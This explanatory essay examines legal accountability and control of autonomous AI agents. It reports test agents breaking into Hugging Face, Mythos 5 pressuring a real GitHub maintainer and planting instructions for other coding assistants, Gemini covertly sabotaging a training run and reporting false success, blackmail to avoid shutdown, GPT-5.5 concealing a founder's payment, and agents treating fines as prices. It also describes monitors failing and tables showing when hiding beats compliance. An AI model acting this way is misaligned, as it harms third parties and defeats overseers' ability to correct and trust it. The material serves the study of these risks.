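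OpenAI's case is different because it ran the agents itself, so there was no outside user who could count as the one gaining access. A court could more easily find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI did so intentionally, which requires more than even gross carelessness, and OpenAI's instructions to the agents had ruled out the attack.

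### When a lawful order leads to a crime

The problem gets worse if an agent hires people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a misaligned agent that receives a lawful goal from its user but goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime. It can do this in the physical world by paying people through online labour platforms. One platform, RentAHuman, already exists for agents to hire people. In February 2026 an agent used it to look for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona.

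Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to find a cheap second-hand bicycle by Saturday. The agent pays a driver to collect one from a garden and falsely tells him that the owner has agreed to sell it. If a human had sent the driver, the law would treat that human as the thief and the driver as an innocent instrument. Here the driver believes his client has bought the bicycle, and the woman asked only for a lawful purchase. Only the agent knew the truth, if it can be said to know anything, and the law does not regard it as capable of having a guilty mind.

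An agent could also encourage a person to commit a crime. In English law it takes very little encouragement to make someone an accessory. Krook cites a 1997 Court of Appeal case, under which it would be enough for a husband to answer "oh goody" on hearing that someone plans to kill his wife. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." He was later caught with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a human who had encouraged him like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must intend to help or encourage the crime. The judge who sentenced Chail did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

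Krook proposes making users and the people their agents hire strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be an offence that requires intent. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks.

The offence of bypassing safeguards is easy to defend, because it punishes something a person chose to do. Strict criminal liability for users is much harder to defend, because it could convict people who were careful, and that is harder to justify than making them pay compensation. As agents' misbehaviour becomes better known, more of it becomes a "common knowledge" risk, and Alice could be convicted for something she had told her agent not to do. The driver could be convicted for believing what his client's agent told him.

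A court could also look for the missing intention in the machine. The legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose five factors for treating an AI system's conduct as intentional. This has some merit, since many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then carried on. But even if a court accepted that the agents intended the attack, it would still need someone to convict. It could attribute their intention to OpenAI, which had told them not to attack, or it could convict the agents themselves, but they would first have to be made legal persons.

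### California v. OpenAI

Bonta, California's attorney general, has avoided the problem of intent by suing OpenAI over the company's own conduct. He filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants whom the state may name later. Neither of its two claims requires the state to prove that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face.

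The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had deliberately left out or removed safeguards and had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. If this is true, OpenAI had already deceived the public before any agent reached Hugging Face. That makes the claim easier to prove than one that depends on an agent's motives.

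The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the value of unsafe tests to society does not justify the damage they could do to companies, government bodies and internet users. California's courts have applied nuisance law to more than noise and smells. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. But those companies had promoted the hazard deliberately, whereas OpenAI will no doubt say that it was trying to contain its agents.

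Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint alleges that in one of them, in June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites.

The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models. It also seeks the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of any profits from the misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to only $200,000 per defendant. It could find many more violations, for instance by counting every person OpenAI misled. Civil penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would probably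 have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. This is a weak defence, because if every lab knows about the problem, it is harder for any of them to call the harm unforeseeable. It may still be a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission are also making inquiries, but neither has yet made a finding against the company.

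### What the law can and cannot reach

The law handles an agent's unauthorized actions best when a company misinformed its own customer, ignored a known danger or sold a product that injured someone. It handles them worst when strangers lose money even though everyone behind the agent was careful. It also has very few ways to punish anyone for a crime that only the agent chose to commit.

| Unsanctioned action | Who would have to pay? | Who could be guilty of a crime that requires intent? |
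|---|---|---|
| A company's chatbot promises a customer a discount that does not exist | The company | Nobody, unless someone meant to deceive |
| A developer has warnings that its agents are escaping, continues the test, and they break into another company | Probably the developer, if the victim can establish a duty of care | Probably nobody |
| A defective household agent injures someone in the EU | The manufacturer, even if it was careful, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | Probably nobody |
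| An assistant breaks into a server although every party took reasonable care | Probably nobody | Nobody |
| An agent deceives a driver into stealing a bicycle for a user who asked for a lawful purchase | Perhaps the deployer or developer, if it was careless | Nobody |

Even victims who have a legal claim may not find it worth bringing. Someone who lost a few hundred dollars to identity theft after the break-in at Z would need expert evidence about a model's training, and would face companies that could spend far more on the case than she had lost. Some members of IMDA's group suggested making the companies disprove fault, rather than making victims prove it. Company Y would then have to show that it had tested its agent properly, and it is much better placed than she is to produce evidence about that testing.

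## The argument that unaccountable agents may pursue goals people would not endorse

Even if the law made Company Y pay for the break-in at Z, the agent itself would have had nothing to lose. DeBardeleben thinks this accountability asymmetry matters because the prospect of consequences is one of the things that keep human employees honest. Set out in steps, his reasoning is roughly this:

1. When people act on behalf of others, the consequences they expect for themselves help to keep their conduct close to what others would endorse.
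2. An AI agent faces no such consequences.
3. An agent's goals come from training that nobody fully controls, so they may diverge from what people would endorse.
4. So where they do diverge, the agent has nothing of its own at stake to restrain it at the moment it chooses.

The conclusion is fairly modest. Good training, a locked door or a watchful human might still stop the agent.

### A simulation that won't finish

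DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes his main example from scientific computing. A laboratory asks an agent to fix a set of physics simulations that keep failing. The agent can read the error logs, change the settings and run the simulations again. Suppose the simulations are failing because something is wrong with the physics, and the first sign is a drift in a quantity that should stay constant, such as total energy. The agent could add artificial damping, accept a less precise solution or switch off the check that detects the drift. Any of these might get the simulations to finish, but could also hide the problem from the scientists.

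A human scientist could take the same shortcuts, but her career might suffer if a colleague found out. An agent may be just as good at predicting that someone will find out, but DeBardeleben argues that predicting a consequence is different from bearing it. If the agent's objective is only to get the simulations to finish, better prediction might even help it find shortcuts that cause problems later.

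He distinguishes four things that people tend to conflate when they call an agent trustworthy. The last, "structural trust", is confidence in the arrangements around an agent rather than in the agent itself.

| | Acts on | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Steer the model towards intended conduct | Give the model a stake in the outcome |
| Accountability | A human actor | Make that person's future depend on what they do now | Carry over automatically to a system without such a stake |
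| Liability | The deployer or vendor | Give organisations a reason to prevent and repair harm | Reach the model, except through decisions about how to deploy it |
| Structural trust | The setup in which the agent works | Limit the agent's authority and make its important actions reviewable and reversible | Turn the model into a responsible actor |

The second premise is hard to dispute for today's agents. Engineers can retrain a model, take away its tools or shut it down, but most deployed models have no lasting interests that these measures could harm. The first and third premises are more open to question.

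### Do people behave well because they fear the consequences?

DeBardeleben relies on the claim that no society depends on good character alone, which is weaker than the claim that people would behave badly without fear. He leaves that second question open. The weaker claim seems right. For example, hospitals hire conscientious doctors and still investigate unexpected deaths.

How much the fear of a penalty matters depends on the person. Suppose a scientist would gain 10 units by hiding a failed simulation, while her conscience counts for 6 against hiding it and the expected penalty counts for 5. She reports the failure because 11 outweighs 10, but she would hide it if there were no penalty. A colleague whose conscience counts for 12 would report the failure with or without the penalty.

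The first scientist was already tempted, so the missing penalty did not give her a worse goal. Similarly, an agent's lack of accountability removes one check on goals that have diverged from ours for other reasons, such as a badly chosen reward, but it does not cause the divergence. An agent with a strong enough trained aversion to hiding failures would not need that check. For a mediocre agent, the laboratory has to build a second safeguard, which accountability already provides for a scientist with a mediocre conscience.

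Consequences can also make people behave worse. If the laboratory's director wants good news, the scientist who reports the failure may lose her promotion. DeBardeleben acknowledges that the pressure on people is often weak and not always fair, but he says less about cases where it encourages bad behavior. An agent has the advantage here of having no promotion to lose. That advantage disappears if its training rewarded it for finishing tasks, because it may then pursue a finished simulation as strongly as an ambitious scientist would.

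Deterrence may also fail against much more powerful agents, whether they are people or machines. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states deter one another partly because each can do the other serious damage, and they doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself. If they are right about deterrence, the restraint described in the first premise would be weakest for the most powerful agents, even if those agents had something to lose. They also accept, however, that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction.

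### Does intelligence bring good goals?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more intelligent agents do not automatically have better goals. If he is right, the third premise will not become less worrying just because models become more intelligent. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's example, a machine far more intelligent than any human has the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

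Müller and Cannon object that a machine better than us at every other kind of reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning. If people can ask themselves whether their goals are sensible, so could the machine, and it would presumably conclude that making paperclips does not justify using up the universe. Railton, more cautiously, draws partly on studies of psychopaths to suggest that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Highly intelligent systems would then tend to acquire moral abilities by default.

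In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that these objections confuse understanding morality with caring about it. The paperclip machine might write excellent ethics papers and be able to reconsider its goal, but it would have no motive to change that goal, because with a different one it would probably make fewer paperclips.

People sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them, so Dung has to explain why a machine would not. He suggests that a machine's final goal may be like our drive to eat, which nobody reasons their way out of. This is not entirely convincing, because a hunger striker still wants to eat but refuses to for a moral reason, and other people need a machine to refuse in the same way, even if its goal stays the same. He also suggests that developers fix many AI systems' goals through a reward that does not depend on the system's own reasoning.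 This is more plausible, although a system can learn a goal different from the one its developers tried to reward.

Another objection comes from metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. Häggström argues that a superintelligence would have to be moral if there are objective moral truths, if we can know them, and if anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Philosophers call the last view *internalism*. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

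Dung grants all three views but still thinks the argument fails, because internalism is only a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist concludes that it did not really judge killing to be wrong, but that conclusion does not make people any safer from the machine.

Dung therefore makes a good case that a very intelligent agent *could* have bad goals. DeBardeleben's argument also requires a reasonable chance that real agents will have them. Dung notes that developers can train systems to pursue silly rewards with great skill, but he leaves open whether they could do the same for systems with the wide range of abilities that real-world work requires. Railton's suggestion that intelligent systems tend to turn out moral is also compatible with the orthogonality thesis, so testing it requires observing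 how intelligent systems behave.

### Knowing that an attack would hurt someone

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. When its first attempts did not work, Mythos 5 targeted a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The attack failed, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

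Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise, so it may have honestly mistaken them for fictional people. To test this, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with altered information. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and made up to 16 edits, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs, they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns and simulated the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed. In others, they only asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

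After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The direct order stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs, while the facts about the victim had stopped it in none. This weakens the hope that moral understanding can substitute for accountability. A principal can forbid the harms she thinks of, but she needs the agent to avoid the others without being told.

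Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same experiment on seven models, and six frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

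The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also produced poor arguments for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would permit the attack.

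They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task, though their evidence is only indirect. Lack of ability does not explain it well, because Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. People reason this way too, but a human tester who would face prosecution if the maintainer were real has a strong reason to check. The maintainer bore the consequences of Mythos 5's error. This case is probably the best illustration of what DeBardeleben thinks is missing, although it does not prove that a stake in the outcome would have made the model more careful.

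In other cases, the models had a better reason for their false belief. Anthropic found four incidents in which evaluators had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

To see whether the behaviour was common, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified target, and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else.

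| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
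| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because it might have attacked if attacking had been easier.

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have been less careful in the test than it would be with real people, because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. All the models were doing hacking challenges with their usual safeguards against hacking switched off, so the rates are weak evidence of how an agent that books restaurants would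 behave.

Kumari reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays of the GitHub incident from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. It is therefore fairly well established that a model can know an attack is harmful and carry it out anyway. Because the rates differ so much between models of broadly similar ability, something other than intelligence must explain the difference.

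### Can training supply the missing restraint?

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in simulations where they could do harm for reasons of their own. Some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and others took part in corporate espionage. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic then changed its training, partly by adding material that explains the principles behind good behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) notes that the company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. If the progress is real, training can give AI agents at least some of the restraint that accountability gives people.

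In the original tests, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. If this pattern holds, a developer who relied on test results would overestimate how well the training had worked.

Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures and found several. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project that was about to train an AI model in a way meant to remove its capacity for introspection. Gemini objected that this would leave the model unable to withdraw its consent, but the project's leader overruled it and restricted what it could post. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the run would attract attention, so it left a file full of zeros where the training program would load it in place of the approved data. The run finished normally but did not do what the team wanted, and Gemini reported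 a success. It admitted what it had done only after the leader asked several direct questions.

Gemini secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did something similar in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs combined. But many of those ten interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they had adjusted the scenario until some of them failed. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test.

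The secrecy is the worst part of this case, since a team that knows its agent has refused can at least argue with it. But Gemini acted on a moral concern about the model the team was training, one strong enough to override its instructions. Instilling values in an agent can therefore prevent some disobedience while also causing a new kind.

Other tests have had better results. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, although when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

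Most of this evidence comes from simulations. In 2025 Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use, but Lynch and colleagues have since described a case. It involved an agent built with OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad permissions and tools for personal use. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected the agent's code, the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind.

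### When the agent obeys and the principal is the problem

In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Marcus, the founder of a failed start-up, uses GPT-5.5 to help him wind up the company. He has paid himself $35,000 as a "consulting fee". He asks the agent to tell the investors that $180,000 is left for them, although the company's lawyer has told him not to send any figure until she has approved it. The agent sends notices to all 11. When one investor asks why the figure seems low, it drafts a friendly reply that leaves out the payment. It then replaces the line that records the payment with a vague reference to reserves. It refuses only when Marcus asks it to rewrite the board's minutes.

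More accountability to Marcus would not have helped here. If GPT-5.5 had been an employee who feared losing its job, it would have had one more reason to do as he asked. Accountability pushes agents to do what the people who impose the consequences want, so the first premise holds only if those people want what others would endorse, or have to answer to someone who does. A human bookkeeper would have been accountable to the courts as well as to Marcus, and might have feared a prosecutor more than she feared him.

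In another run of the same simulation, GPT-5.5 sent the notices, found stronger evidence of fraud, passed it to the lawyer and warned investors not to rely on the figure, even though Marcus had told it to stop. The investors would probably approve. But Gemini sabotaged a research project because it was also willing to act against a principal on its own judgement, and a developer may find it hard to train a model to report fraud this way without also making it willing to sabotage work.

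### Whose values?

Arvan (2022) argues in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* that every way of giving agents values good enough that they help honest principals and refuse dishonest ones creates its own control problem. He distinguishes three kinds of machine.

An *Inhuman* moral agent follows moral rules without understanding them as we do. Suppose developers tell a machine to satisfy people's preferences but ignore any preference for making others suffer, and define suffering as visible distress. The machine might try to free every prisoner and stop parents from sending badly behaved children to their rooms. The developers could refine the rule by rating the machine's decisions, but they could not be sure that it would draw the same distinction as they do in cases they had not tested.

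A *Better-Human* agent reasons roughly as we do but without faults such as selfishness and weakness of will. Arvan fears that removing some faults will magnify others. Selfishness and weakness of will sometimes stop people from following a moral theory to a terrible conclusion. His example is Thanos, a film villain who kills half of all living things so that the rest can flourish. If anything, Thanos has too much conscience. Gemini's sabotage was a much milder case of moral conviction without enough restraint.

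A *Human-Like* agent has a moral psychology like ours, so it would probably share our failings. It might also be conscious and have a claim to rights, in which case people could not control it however they liked. Arvan's "new control problem" is how to make sure such machines and humans have a morally appropriate amount of control over each other.

Arvan admits that his arguments do not prove any of these problems insoluble, and he relies rather heavily on film plots. Current models also don't fit neatly into his categories, since they learn from a vast amount of human writing and then from developers' corrections. But his third category raises a difficulty for DeBardeleben's argument. The machine most likely to respond to accountability as people do is also the most likely to misbehave as they do, and accountability has never completely prevented human misbehavior.

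van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, think that nobody will ever align an autonomous system completely. Somebody has to choose the values, and not everyone can take part in the choice. A short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one will contain conflicts. Values change over time. And developers may be unable to teach a machine all the exceptions and background assumptions that people rely on. The first of these is the strongest reason to call full alignment impossible, because if people disagree about what an agent should do, no agent can satisfy them all. The last shows only that it is difficult.

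They suggest asking instead when the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable. Nobody can build a playground where children never fall, but the builder can limit the height of the climbing frame and put something soft underneath it. In their view, the remaining risk is acceptable only if there are credible *limits* to the harm, those who tolerate the risk can *justify* it publicly, and people can *revise* the assessment, as they would if hotter summers made a metal slide hot enough to burn children. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not fully settle how they should decide.

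The second condition is the most demanding. It depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and whether those who suffer harm can get protection or redress. OpenAI's hacking test would have failed this condition even if the agents had done much less damage, because OpenAI accepted the risk and Hugging Face, which bore much of it, had no say. The condition also brings back a kind of accountability that does not depend on the agent's motives, since it requires people to justify the risk to those who bear it.

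### Separating the agent from its approver

DeBardeleben's remedy does not depend on the agent caring about consequences either. His rule is that whatever proposes an action should not be the only thing that approves and audits it. In the case of the failing simulations, he would divide the work as follows:

- One component drafts a change to the settings.
- A critic examines the change together with the evidence about why the simulations failed.
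- A gate holds back sensitive changes until someone, or some independent system, approves them.
- The component that carries out the change can work only in a restricted area.
- An auditor later reviews the whole sequence of changes.

The auditor is there to catch problems that build up through small steps, each of which can look reasonable. An agent might relax one check and later another, until nobody can tell whether the results are valid.

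This would probably have caught Gemini. The training program loaded its file without comparing it with the approved data, and the team had disabled its safety checks. The leader later uncovered the sabotage by asking a few direct questions, so similar questions before the run might have prevented it.

The most obvious drawback of requiring approvals is delay, which takes away some of the benefit of using an agent. DeBardeleben accepts that a system which stops whenever it is uncertain will sometimes be annoying. He would match the controls to the possible damage, with very few for an assistant that only summarises logs and many more for an agent that can alter data and submit jobs. This works only if the organisation has judged the danger correctly, and OpenAI, for example, had not expected its agents to get out.

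A second reviewer is also less useful if it tends to make the same judgments as the first. DeBardeleben cites a simulation in which an AI judge declined to report an agent's sabotage because it shared the agent's objection to the work. Using models from different companies helps somewhat, but they are trained on similar material and may miss the same problems. OpenAI's agents had hundreds of potential critics on their message board, but one of those critics posted the "GO" that another treated as permission.

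A reviewer also should not rely on the agent's own explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues report an incident at Anthropic in which the company's software for reviewing agents' conduct would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look justified. Someone therefore has to collect separate evidence for the reviewer.

DeBardeleben anticipates the complaint that he is only renaming ordinary safety engineering, and largely accepts it. Banks and power stations have long separated those who propose an action from those who approve it. He argues that with an autonomous agent, these routine controls must partly replace the restraint that fear of consequences would impose on a person.

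The critic, the gate and the auditor serve that purpose only if the person who sets them up wants them to. Marcus could have appointed all three himself and told them to ignore the $35,000. The investors needed a gate that he did not control, such as a rule that no notice could go out until the company's lawyer had approved the figure.

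## The view that consequences should reach the agent itself

DeBardeleben would surround an AI agent with reviewers and gates because the agent has nothing of its own to lose. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two law professors and a philosopher, think the law could give it something to lose. In *How to Count AIs*, they propose a new kind of company that people would own and AIs would run. If the AIs caused harm, a court could take the company's money, leaving the AIs less to spend on their goals.

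### Why liability for people falls short

Their opening example takes place in 2030. An AI assistant offers to speed up a man's home internet, and he taps "yes". The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to survey nearby routers. Three months later two FBI agents visit him because his home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. An AI agent with an unfamiliar build number approved the arrangement, but nobody admits to running it, and the agents that surveyed the routers no longer exist.

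Before a court can make any human pay, someone has to identify the human behind the agent. Arbel and colleagues call a link between an AI's action and a human principal *thin identity*. A bank's identity checks similarly link a payment to a person.

Thin identity would help victims sue, but the principal might be dead, bankrupt or abroad. Even a principal who can be sued and can pay may have had no practical way to prevent the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only Walmart, it would not reach the employee, the one person who knew about the plan and could easily have stopped it.

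The comparison works well for Alice, who could have prevented the break-in at Z only by staying up all night. It works less well for the developer, because a developer trains its model, while Walmart does not create its employees' characters. But training gives the developer only loose control over an agent's goals, which also depend on its standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it comes across while working.

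### Finding the right agent to punish

A penalty deters an agent only if it falls on that agent, or on something the agent cares about. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty all her own property before a court can seize it. The law needs to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

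*Thick identity* means identifying an AI agent as a distinct, lasting unit with its own goals. This is hard because a developer can copy an agent, replace the model inside it halfway through a job or delete it when the job is done. Models from several companies can also work as a team. Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from the numbers that make up its model, and two agents that behave alike may have different goals.

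OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case show how hard it can be to decide whether to count agents separately. Each had its own task, which is a reason to do so. But some agreed to ruin their own results to help the others, much like the second pair of twins, and penalizing only one of those agents would probably have achieved little.

### A company owned by people and run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues call their solution an "algorithmic corporation", or *A-corp*. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public register would list its human owners, who would normally risk only the money they had put in.

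When someone sets up an A-corp, an AI manager receives a secret digital key that works as a master signature. The manager can use it to issue certificates that give other AIs narrower powers. In the home internet example, one copy of the assistant might get permission to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check the certificate against the register in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a website is genuine.

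An act performed with a valid certificate would count as the A-corp's act. The A-corp could not avoid responsibility by saying that a junior AI had misunderstood its job, because the law would not recognize the junior AI as a separate entity. The certificate would identify the A-corp, and the register would identify its owners.

This suits purchases and contracts better than crimes. An agent that breaks into a server would not present its certificate, so investigators would have to trace it by other means. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough because some agents will lie and some of their customers will prefer not to ask. They want the law eventually to require agents that act in public to use A-corps, and businesses to check that they do.

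Arbel and colleagues use the certificates to establish thin identity and rely on scarcity to establish thick identity. An agent needs computing power, and usually money, whatever its goals, so an AI that controls an A-corp's resources has a reason to keep them from AIs that would use them for something else.

Suppose one copy of a model has to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another copy wants to send the same user to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the A-corp's key, it might let the Copenhagen copy compare taxi fares to the airport, but it would be foolish to let that copy buy the tickets. The Istanbul copy could still give small jobs to AIs with different goals and, in return, let them use some of the A-corp's computing power for their own purposes. Over time it might trust some of them with more.

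Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI, and their A-corps will waste money on competing projects. An A-corp that runs out of money can no longer pay for the computing power its AIs need to run, so the survivors should be those that behave like a single agent with coherent goals. No one would need to know how many AIs an A-corp contained, or what their goals were, to apply the law to it.

This cleverly avoids a hard problem, but it is a prediction based on how human firms behave. It also gives no reason to expect *good* goals. An A-corp devoted to selling fake medicine could be coherent and would survive if courts rarely caught it.

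It is also unclear how much the AIs would have to lose, since the money belongs to the human owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who doesn't share her AI's goals could take all the money out and close the A-corp. They suggest that if the AI performs well, she might let it spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Without such a salary, a fine might not frustrate any of the AI's own goals.

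### When does a penalty deter?

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that people obey a rule when the penalty they expect is greater than the gain from breaking it. Suppose an agent would gain 10 from a harmful act and lose 40 if a court punished it. These numbers measure how far each result would advance or set back the agent's goals, not dollars.

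| Chance of being caught | Cost of hiding | Expected penalty | Net result of acting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 8 | +2 | Acts |
| 30% | 0 | 12 | −2 | Refrains |
| 10%, after hiding | 1 | 4 | +5 | Acts and hides |

If the agent can't hide, it acts whenever the chance of being caught is below 25%. If hiding cuts that chance to 10% and lowers its payoff by 1, hiding is the best option in either case, so the penalty makes the agent more secretive without improving its behavior. To deter it, the court would have to raise the penalty above 90, or someone would have to make hiding lower its payoff by more than 6.

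A larger penalty may not be possible, because a court cannot take 40 from an A-corp with assets worth only 30. If the most it can lose is 30 and the chance of being caught is 30%, the expected penalty is 9, and the agent acts even without hiding.

Deterrence also depends on the agent still wanting something when the penalty arrives. Alice's agent wanted to book one class. A fine three months later would not have affected that goal, so the threat of one would not have deterred the agent, however likely it was to be caught. Many of OpenAI's agents seem to have thought their tasks were already hopeless, so a threat to make them fail would not have deterred them much either. Deterrence therefore suits an AI that runs a business for years much better than one that finishes a job and stops.

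An obvious objection is that this view treats software as though it had human wants and fears. Arbel and colleagues reply that they mean only that agents behave in ways that tend to achieve goals. They point out that even bacteria change direction when the chemicals around them change, and we can observe this without deciding whether bacteria feel fear. This answers the worry about consciousness, but only experiments can show whether an agent that avoids a slow computer will also avoid a lawsuit.

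### What agents do when they hear about a fine

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models as Penny, a purchasing assistant that had to choose one of five toner cartridge suppliers. An environmental regulation favoured suppliers with a particular certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. They varied how firmly the rule was worded and what Penny was told about enforcement, and repeated each combination 25 times.

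In the "small fine" version, an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of purchases that followed the rule.

| Model | Firm command, no fine mentioned | Firm command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine mentioned | Neutral statement, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
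| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |

These models often obeyed the rule until they heard about the fine. A purchaser that cared only about cost would have broken it just as readily with no fine as with a small one. Okamoto and colleagues compare the models to parents in a well-known study of daycare centres, who collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently treating it as a price.

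Bigger penalties could reverse the effect. Under the firm command, Gemini always followed the rule when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Compliance also rose when Penny heard that another company had been fined. With the neutral wording and the small fine, it rose from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. But a few models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, mostly followed the rule whatever the researchers told them about fines.

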